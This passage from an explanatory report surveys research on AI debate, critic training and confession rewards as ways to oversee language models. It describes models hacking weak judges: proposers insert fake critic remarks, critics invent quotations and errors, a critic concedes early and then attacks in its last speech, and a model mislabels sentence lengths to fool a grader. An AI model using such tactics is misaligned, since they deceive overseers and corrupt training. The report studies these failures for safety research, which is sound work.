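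| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate. In all three successful pairings, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions helps training more than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more of them.

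Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's objection rather than just summarise it. The debater model found checking easier than solving in every pairing, but two pairings still didn't benefit, so that advantage isn't enough by itself. In those two, the critic couldn't help because it was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

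The evidence for the two conditions is suggestive but limited. The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't separate their effects. The three successful pairings were also the most capable.

The critic may influence the verdict much more than the judge's own checking does. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that the larger Qwen judge's recall fell from 87.5% when the critic was right to 46.6% when it was wrong. Harder questions explain part of the drop, because critics make more mistakes on them. But the researchers conclude that the judge was probably "rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to check the solution independently.

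The update adds three pairings on mathematics problems, two of which did better with debate than with consultancy. One of these successes is doubtful. The gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.750 when it read only the solution, 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, so debate did better only because consultancy lowered the score. The larger Qwen judge did improve with debate, from 0.641 when it read only the solution to 0.690.

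### Why rebuttals made no difference

Almost all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first response. With the Gemini pairing, macro-F1 was 0.906 after a full debate and 0.896 when the judge saw only the solution and that response. For Claude, the figures were 0.773 and 0.761. In the three original successes, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases.

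This makes sense for these tasks because a critic can name an input on which a program fails, or a cell that breaks the proposed rule, and the judge can check it immediately. In the prime-counting debate, by contrast, the judge can't check anything until the debaters have halved the range many times. The result is a good reason to save money on rebuttals when labelling short solutions, but it provides little evidence about arguments that are too large for a single objection to settle.

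In this format, the critic's initial choice is the only concession that matters. If the critic agrees with a wrong solution, the judge loses the objection that debate was supposed to provide, and later speeches are unlikely to restore it.

A commenter, Julian, objected that the format isn't really adversarial and sounds like a "scaffolded grader", a single grading system with an extra step. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it isn't adversarial and replied that their intended reward scheme would give one debater a positive reward and the other a negative one when they disagree. Agreement would earn nothing, unless both were wrong, in which case both would lose.

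Whether this scheme rewards an honest critic depends on the judge. Suppose every gain or loss is 1 point and the judge's verdict determines who was right. A critic has found an error but expects the judge to believe its objection only 30% of the time. Objecting scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average. If the critic agrees instead, it loses a point only if the judge rejects the solution unaided. If that happens 10% of the time, agreeing scores −0.1 points on average, so the critic does better by not reporting the error. Shah found the same problem in Demski's rule, and win-or-lose scoring would avoid it here too.

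Developers could avoid this by using known answers to decide who was wrong. A critic that detected an error would then lose a full point for agreeing and gain one for objecting. But this works only for questions with known answers, which don't need a judge.

### What a judge's accuracy shows about incentives

When researchers assign opposite sides at random, the judge's accuracy is also the honest side's win rate. Michael and colleagues' judges were 84% accurate. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, a debater who is always honest would average +0.68 with those judges and one who always lies would average −0.68, which favors honesty as a general policy.

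A debater that could choose its side for each question and predict the judge's mistakes perfectly would win every debate, by telling the truth on the 84% of questions where the truth wins and lying on the other 16%. No model can predict a judge that well, but the models in Carro and colleagues' experiment already chose sides to suit the judge after reading a short description of the judge. A judge's high average accuracy therefore doesn't show that honesty is rewarded on a particular question.

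Accuracy can also be high because the dishonest side argues badly. Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. The honest side's mistakes are easier to count. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Counting the dishonest side's missed chances would require inventing better lies and guessing whether the judge would have believed them.

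The format may also have let debaters avoid each other's points. In 21% of the debates that judges got wrong, a debater had failed to respond to the opponent. OpenAI's rule that debaters must concede or challenge every objection would not have allowed this. Most of these experiments used free-form debate, the subject of Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues' *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

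The most relevant evidence on incentives is how judges' accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that it rises, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller rise. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which used questions about common misconceptions, judges did better as their general ability increased, while stronger debaters did about as well against them as weaker ones. These results are mildly encouraging because they suggest that a more skilful liar gains little if its opponent also improves. But *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* assumes that both debaters really oppose each other, and most of the other studies enforce this by assigning sides.

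Accuracy is even weaker evidence about incentives when the critic may agree. Elasky and colleagues' critics received no reward for any verdict, so they lost nothing by being honest, and they disagreed with wrong solutions because of their instructions and earlier training. The experiment can't show whether their honesty would survive training in which a failed objection lowers the critic's reward and agreement does not.

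## Training by debate: critics that stop conceding

Training tests a critic's honesty more severely than instructions do, because it keeps changing the model towards whatever was rewarded. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early success. Training debaters with assigned sides on QuALITY questions raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain. In 2026, two teams trained critics that could admit the proposer was right, but in both experiments the critics learned to attack correct answers instead.

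### One verdict, two rewards

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's verdicts as the reward. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. It could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

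1. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

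If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the proposer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. A single model plays both roles under different prompts and learns from both. In debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained one proposer with the same judge but no critic, and another with rewards based on the correct answers.

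### What happened to the judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to win by exploiting the judge's errors, which is known as judge hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It often wrote comments into its solutions in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began accepting unjustified steps.

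In one sample problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer answered 2⁷ = 128, because each of the first seven letters may or may not be left. This assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, but the secretary may have typed it already, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. Each set of k earlier letters left therefore allows k + 2 possibilities instead of one, and the total is 704. The proposer's solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", although no critic took part, and the judge accepted the answer.

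Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers that it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts all 70 and 20 of the 30 incorrect ones is right 80% of the time but has an MCC of only 0.51. A judge who accepts five incorrect answers and rejects five correct ones has an MCC of 0.76.

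The judge's MCC fell steadily in training without a critic. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between judging without a critic and training on the correct answers. The gain of 2.1 points is small and based on three runs without a critic and four with one. The stability of debate training matters more than this gain. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and would probably keep training while the reward was still rising, so comparing peaks makes the method without a critic look better than it would probably be in practice.

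Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. To check for the endless cycling that Barnes and colleagues feared in cross-examination, they had proposers and critics from different stages of training debate each other. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear cycles afterwards.

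Judge hacking may be easier to learn than mathematics. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer without a critic learned to hack the judge faster. They suggest this is because a weakness in the judge may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. They also tried two remedies without a critic, having the judge compare two solutions and making the proposer write in short numbered steps, but both did worse than the ordinary judge.

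### Why the critic stopped conceding

The critic conceded often early in training but rarely late in training. The default prompt called it an "Honest Broker", told it that its first duty was to the truth, and instructed it to confirm correct solutions. Another prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics trained under either prompt ended up behaving the same way.

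The reward explains why. Let a be the chance that the judge rejects an answer after the critic attacks it, and c the chance that the judge rejects it after the critic confirms it. The critic expects a from attacking and c from conceding, so attacking is better whenever

a > c

This condition does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the answer is correct, and the judge would reject it 2% of the time after a confirmation and 14% of the time after a clever quibble. The critic gets 0.02 on average for confirming the answer and 0.14 for quibbling. Demski's rule would take away 2 points if the proposer convincingly rebutted the quibble, but here a failed attack scores no worse than an honest concession. Conceding could score higher only if an attack left the judge more confident in the answer than a concession would.

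Training also gave the critic many chances to learn this. The procedure often fixed one solution and sampled several critiques of it. If the critic conceded in one critique and earned nothing, but complained about the problem's wording in another and won one of eight votes, the complaint earned 0.125 more. Kenton and colleagues saw critics make such complaints, for example by questioning whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes earned a fraction of the reward but seldom won a majority.

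Averaging the votes gives a smoother training signal, but it rewards arguments that almost never persuade the judge. If the critic instead needed five of the eight votes, a quibble with a 12.5% chance of winning each vote independently would succeed only about 0.1% of the time. That would nearly remove the reward for quibbling, though conceding would still earn no more. It would also remove most of the reward for a true objection that persuades only two or three votes, which critics need while they learn to explain real errors.

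Some late critiques were honest. In one debate, the proposer derived a lower bound on a quantity by requiring a certain equation to have suitable solutions, then assumed the quantity could reach that bound. The critic pointed out that it couldn't, because the equation has only one real root at that value, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. In another debate, the proposer, Alice, correctly solved a problem about logarithms and checked the special case in which the first term is zero. The critic said "Alice is wrong" and claimed that the check contradicted her method. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

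Critics also found a way to avoid conceding without asserting anything false. The second prompt told a critic that couldn't find an error not to call the solution correct, since it might have missed one, and to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. In one debate, a critic asked the judge to "please carefully examine" a derivative that the proposer had calculated correctly. The advice is reasonable, but the critic could also have said how hard it had looked and how confident it was, which the reward gives it no reason to do.

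### How a dishonest critic can help the proposer learn

The proposer kept its accuracy even though the critic was attacking correct answers. The proposer learns from the difference between its rewards for right and wrong answers, and a critic can increase that difference even if it causes some unfair rejections. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

| Situation | Judge accepts right answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Extra reward for being right |
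|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, and the proposer has learned to fool the judge | 95% | 85% | 0.10 |
| A critic attacks every answer | 80% | 35% | 0.45 |
| A critic wins almost every debate | 4% | 2% | 0.02 |

In the second row, the critic lies about every correct answer, but the proposer still gains more than four times as much from being right as it would without a critic, because true objections persuade the judge more often than false ones. In the third row, the critic has learned to win regardless of the truth, and the proposer gains almost nothing from being right.

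DeepMind's preliminary experiments ended up close to the third row. Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer. The critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point to the critic's advantage in moving second. The critic reads the solution before choosing its attack, so the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

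The successful runs therefore depended on the word limit. The critic's reward fell in proportion to how far it exceeded the limit, though its private reasoning could be any length. With a limit of 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held up. The team now thinks debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the debaters.

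A critic can name a wrong step in a competition problem within 150 words, but may need several paragraphs to explain why a subtle error in a long research report matters. In OpenAI's physics debates, honest debaters had trouble explaining a change of meaning in forty words. A tighter limit restrains a dishonest critic, but it also helps a dishonest proposer whose error takes many words to explain.

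### A weaker judge and instructions to deceive

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words. Its verdicts worsened fastest without a critic, more slowly with a critique, and most slowly when the proposer could also write a rebuttal. With a rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and only a critique. Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge.

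The critic was far less honest with the weakened judge. It routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it used capitals for emphasis. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The proposer answered with capitals and accusations of its own, but the rebuttals still helped, perhaps because invented quotations are easy to point out.

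In another test, the researchers instructed the debaters to deceive, telling the proposer to hide a subtle mistake that led to a wrong answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers suspect that giving the right answer was the easier way to win.

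They also told critics facing the weakened judge to make it reach the wrong verdict. Early in training, these critics often conceded when the mathematics was plainly flawed. Later they invented arithmetic errors, and training never corrected this. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

These results are encouraging about the proposer, although an instruction to lie is a mild test. The model had no goal of its own that lying would serve, so it lost nothing by disobeying. The results are discouraging about the critic, because training led it to ignore its instruction to be honest, just as it led the proposer to ignore its instruction to deceive. In both roles, the model kept only the behaviour that the judge rewarded.

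### Draws and rewards for the truth

One way to keep critics conceding is to let a debate end in a draw, so that a critic doesn't lose by agreeing. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, training with draws did no better than training without a critic, and possibly did worse.

A simple example suggests one possible reason. Suppose the critic can call a draw, which gives each side half a point. It then scores better by calling a draw whenever it has less than a 50% chance of defeating an answer. This keeps it from attacking correct answers. But if it finds a real error and has only a 30% chance of convincing the judge, it will also call a draw, and the proposer will get half a point for a wrong answer. If a draw were worth only 0.1 points, the critic would raise the true objection, but it would also raise every false objection with more than a 10% chance of success.

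Another way is to reward the critic for the accuracy of the verdict. The team kept the proposer fixed and used the correct answers to train critics on two tasks. In the first, the critic only had to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the second, the team rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict, so confirming a correct solution earned as much reward as exposing a wrong one. The critic improved only slowly on this second task.

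Success at the first task makes it unlikely that critics attack correct answers mainly because they can't recognise them. The slow progress at the second is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too resistant to changing its verdicts. A critic also has little to add when the judge would have been right anyway. Since the judge rules only on the final answer, finding a flaw in the reasoning isn't enough. The critic may have to solve the whole problem and persuade the judge of its own solution, which is much harder than pointing to one bad step.

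This reward requires known answers, so developers would also have to hope that a critic trained to be honest about competition mathematics stays honest about questions nobody can check.

### Agreeing first and attacking last

Critics learned a stranger tactic in a smaller experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. Wells and colleagues trained copies of the open model Qwen3-30B on the harder problems in the standard MATH collection, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the short format, the judge decided after one solution and one critique. In the long format, the proposer could reply, and the critic then had the last word.

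The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both debate formats did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the correct answers. When Qwen itself was the judge, the methods hardly differed, probably because it recognised correct solutions almost perfectly from the start.

The judge became less reliable as the proposer improved. After about fifty training steps in the long format, the Llama judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply, mostly because it rejected correct solutions more often. The same happened more gradually with the Qwen judge. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not anything was wrong with it, for example by calling it incomplete or unworthy of being called a proof. Wells and colleagues call these attacks "spurious critiques".

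In the long format, the critic often opened by saying that the solution appeared correct, then used its final speech, after the proposer had replied, to declare the solution "INCORRECT". Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab. The critic loses nothing by agreeing at first, because the judge decides only after the last speech. Agreeing may even help the critic, since the proposer has no objection to rebut and no chance to answer the real attack. A concession that a debater can withdraw without penalty is therefore worse than uninformative, because the debater can use it to mislead the opponent.

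Wells and colleagues blame two features of the rules. The critic always gains when the judge rejects the solution and never gains from being honest, and it also has the last word. They propose penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They aren't sure that such changes would produce a robust format, and mention the risk of playing "whack-a-mole" with one failure after another.

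Simultaneous statements should prevent the late surprise, but spurious critiques also appeared in the short format, where the critic had no earlier agreement to abandon. Penalizing spurious critiques addresses the incentive more directly. Like a penalty for feigned confusion, this penalty has to be large enough to offset the chance of escaping detection, and it gives the proposer a reason to call every critique spurious. A third option is to hold the critic to its first position, but under a reward of 1 − r, the critic would then learn never to agree.

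The evidence for the proposer's improvement is weaker than DeepMind's. The main results come from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort refining the debate prompts than those for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes partly to the easier problems, which left the Qwen model little to learn, and to a tight limit on its reasoning. The length of the critiques probably mattered too. Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per turn, more than three times DeepMind's longest limit of 150 words. DeepMind's critics dominated when they had no limit.

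### Choosing the strongest of many critiques

Full training is expensive and hard to analyze afterwards, so Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment imitated it without changing any model. For each question, they had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, then had a weaker judge score the results. Selecting solutions with high scores imitates a proposer that has learned to persuade the judge. Selecting critiques that lower the score imitates a critic that has learned to win.

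They select by a rule called best-of-n: draw n candidates at random, with repeats allowed, and keep the one that the judge scores highest. Out of N candidates, the one ranked k-th from the bottom is the winner with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite wins 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random draw. Because the formula gives every candidate's chance of winning, the researchers could vary the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately without generating more text. Each question still took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost around $500, so the main experiment had only 28 questions, covering programming, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean.

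Selecting the programming solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic but raised it when there was one. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a typical one made almost no difference to average accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on Lean proofs, and optimising the rebuttal also made almost no difference. The prompts told both sides they were "forbidden from conceding", so the experiment measures the effect of objections, not of choosing whether to object or agree.

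On individual programming questions, stronger critiques sometimes helped because they contained a numerical counterexample. One problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with several equal branches, and the proposed formula was wrong. A weak critique reported no mismatch in some small cases and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger one claimed that the answer for two branches of length one should be 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

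Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail on that case. But the correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first tip, one step to return, and three more on average to reach the other tip. The critic correctly rejected the program but gave the wrong answer for this case, and the judge missed the error. The error hardly matters for training the proposer, since the incorrect program still lost. But anyone who used the critique to repair the program would be trying to match the wrong value.

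A follow-up comment on the experiment separates two benefits of many critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. Much of a critic's value may therefore come from giving the judge several independent looks at a solution, which doesn't require rewarding the critic for winning.

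By contrast, DeepMind's preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and the team concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Both findings could be right, because best-of-10 applies far less optimization pressure than a long training run, which gives the proposer time to discover tricks that work on a fixed critic. The sampled critics also had no private reasoning and would list several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which made the judge distrust them. Neither team has compared the two methods on the same questions.

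### Whether the critic has to be honest

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter. In deployment, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty, and say that a lying critic may still be part of "the correct operation of the debate protocol". On this view, a critic that never concedes is useful because the proposer must learn to give answers that withstand the most hostile criticism.

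The mathematics results support this reading. In both training experiments the proposer improved while the critic made spurious objections, and the proposer's accuracy barely fell even when the DeepMind team told the critic to lie. But a lawyer is constrained by an opposing lawyer, a professional code and a judge who knows the usual tricks, whereas DeepMind's critic faced a fixed judge and, in the main runs, had the last word. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found its appeals to a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw" silly and superficial, and they list critics that hack the judge among the main problems left to solve.

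The approach also relies on true objections staying more persuasive than false ones. In mathematics the researchers could check this because they had the answers. On a question of taste or an open-ended research task, a falling acceptance rate could mean that the critic is exposing more errors or that it has learned to persuade the judge to reject good answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest checking such tasks with a more capable judge that is kept out of training. This should catch crude tricks, but a stronger judge may share the weaker one's biases. The proposer might also learn to prefer answers that are hard to criticise, such as vague or conventional ones, over answers that are true but easy to misrepresent.

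Honesty matters more if people want to read the critique. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that developers might sometimes run the whole debate after training to catch bad behaviour. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are right. If the critic objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, then 75% of the answers it objects to are wrong, and 96% of the answers it accepts are right. If it objects to everything, only 25% of the answers it objects to are wrong, the same error rate the user would have assumed without a critic. The user then has to check the content of every objection, which is harder if the critic was trained against a weak judge, because it has had a lot of practice at making bad objections look good.

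Discarding the critic's speeches also doesn't undo what the model learned by writing them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's main argument for debate is that rewarding a model for misconduct in training may make it more willing to misbehave elsewhere. In their experiments, the same network plays both roles, so the model that developers would deploy has also been rewarded for inventing quotations and attacking correct answers. The prompts may keep the two roles apart, but the experiments measured mathematical accuracy and didn't test whether the proposer became less honest in other settings. Training the critic as a separate model would avoid the problem but require twice the memory.

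## Rewarding a model for admitting its own errors

DeepMind's critics stopped conceding because attacking earned a higher reward, and Demski's rule gives no reward for a concession. Developers can instead reward a model for accurately admitting a fault. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such a reward to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. OpenAI published a related method for general-purpose models in December 2025.

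### Checking the critique as well as the proof

In mathematics, a model trained on final answers can reach the right one by bad reasoning, and many theorems have no numerical answer to check. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a verifier to read whole proofs and used its scores to reward a prover. Li and colleagues call this a "debate-like training protocol", because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. No model gains from another's failure, unlike in the debates described so far.

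The verifier lists the faults it finds and gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the score from a human expert. A verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 could therefore earn the full reward even if it justified the score with a fault that wasn't there.

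Shao and colleagues closed it with a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. It gives the critique a quality score, m, of 0 if every reported fault is unfounded, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all are real and the critique has no other defect. The verifier's reward became

(1 − |s′ − s|) · m

or zero if it ignored the required format. An invented fault now wipes out the reward even if the score is right.

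Suppose the verifier thinks a proof has a fatal flaw with probability p. Reporting the flaw earns p on average and passing the proof earns 1 − p, so the verifier should report it whenever p is above 50%. For a minor fault, reporting still earns p, but passing the proof earns 1 − p/2, because a score that is off by half still earns half the reward. The verifier should therefore report a minor fault only if p is above two-thirds. Without the meta-verifier, that threshold would also be 50%, so the meta-verifier specifically discourages doubtful quibbles. By contrast, DeepMind's constant-sum critic could gain from a quibble that persuaded one judge in eight.

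The meta-verifier doesn't penalise missed errors. Under its instructions, a critique that finds nothing wrong counts as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the comparison with s penalises these omissions, so the scheme depends heavily on accurate proof scores.

### What an admission earns

The prover writes a proof and then a critique of its own work, in the same format as the verifier's. This needed training. When Shao and colleagues simply asked the model to do both, it tended to declare its proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They used the reward

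R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z rewards the self-critique by the same formula as before, (1 − |s′ − s|) · m, except that s′ is now the prover's score for its own proof and s is the verifier's. Again, a response in the wrong format earns nothing.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's self-critique | From the proof | From the self-critique | Total |
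|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | Rates the proof correct | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (minor fault) | Admits the fault | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor fault) | Claims the proof is correct | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | Admits the flaw | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | Claims the proof is correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw earns 0.24 points, a little under a third of the 0.76 for a correct proof. That is enough to make honesty the better choice once a proof has failed, but too little to justify writing a bad proof in order to confess. Even a prover that wrongly reported a fatal flaw in its own correct proof would keep the 0.76. A prover that finds a flaw does best to repair it before submitting, which raises the reward from 0.24 to 1.

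A prover earns less for admitting a flaw it suspects but can't find, a problem honest debaters often had when they faced obfuscated arguments. If it gives itself 0 without naming a fault, its score doesn't match its critique, so m is at most 0.5 and the admission earns at most 0.12. A prover that can name the suspected flaw should give itself 0 if the proof has less than a 50% chance of being right, but one that can't should do so only if that chance is below a third.

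### Where the correct scores come from

The scheme needs some external ground truth to start with. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. Mathematicians also graded a set of the verifier's critiques, which provided the training data for the meta-verifier.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder for people to find, and in the last two rounds of training the team replaced the human labels with automatic ones:

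1. The verifier critiques each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every critique that reports a fault, and a majority of several checks must confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed critiques agree on the lowest score given, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

The fourth rule again treats silence as a concession, though after a much more thorough search than one opponent could make. If each critique independently has a 5% chance of exposing a flaw and one confirmed report is enough, 64 critiques will expose it about 96% of the time. More critiques don't help if the verifier can't recognise the flaw at all. The prover may well share such blind spots, because it started each round as a copy of the verifier. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels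 agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

### Whether the prover learned to judge itself

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results, strong for late 2025, came from a long search in which the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem, critiqued each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

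The self-critiques are more relevant here. On problems that the model didn't fully solve, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs. On a set of harder olympiad problems, the team ran 32 separate attempts at each and selected the proof that the prover rated highest. The selected proofs did much better than the average attempt, so the prover's ratings of its own work were informative. However, the team's final verifier graded these proofs, and the prover had trained to agree with verifiers of this kind.

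There is no comparison run without the 0.24 share for self-critique, so it is unclear how much of this honesty came from rewarding it. The evidence that checking the critiques helps is somewhat better. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the reward raised the average quality score of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores for proofs less accurate. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, and a verifier trained on the meta-verifier's scores should do well on them.

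Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained one verifier only on whether its verdicts were right and another on its reasons as well. The first rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs, while the second rejected 72.1% and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to a few proofs at most. The second verifier's reward also differed from DeepSeek's, because it compared the verifier's reasons with an expert's analysis and so penalised missed faults as well as invented ones.

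Kong and colleagues also found that models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Across eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the average share of flawed proofs caught fell by 12.3 percentage points when the model also had to explain the error properly. Rewarding verdicts alone would have counted rejections without a proper explanation as successes.

### OpenAI's separate reward for confessing

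DeepSeek adds the rewards for the proof and the self-critique together. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that rewards the answer and the self-report separately. The model first answers the user. A system message then asks for a confession, a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer.

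Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare rewarding confessions to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and keep whatever it gained by misbehaving. Rule 36 gives litigants similar but weaker protection by stopping anyone from using an admission in another case. Rewarding confessions shouldn't encourage misbehaviour, because the model also earns a reward for accurately reporting that it followed every instruction, and the reward is used to train only the confession.

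The case for paying is that an admission is easier to check than a denial. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession, and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. Confessing pays whenever

v > d

Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming task where the model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating gets more reward on average than an honest attempt. If the judge of the confession is equally easy to fool, a model that cheated can also convince it half the time that it didn't. But the model can instead confess and show exactly how it cheated, and that should convince the judge more than half the time.

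OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking on confessions and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage covers all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in half, about 9%. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confess to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

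One experiment used a deliberately weak judge. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting bad answers. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. This supports the idea that honesty can be the easier way to earn a reward even when the judge is poor, although a miscounted sentence is easy to check once someone points it out.

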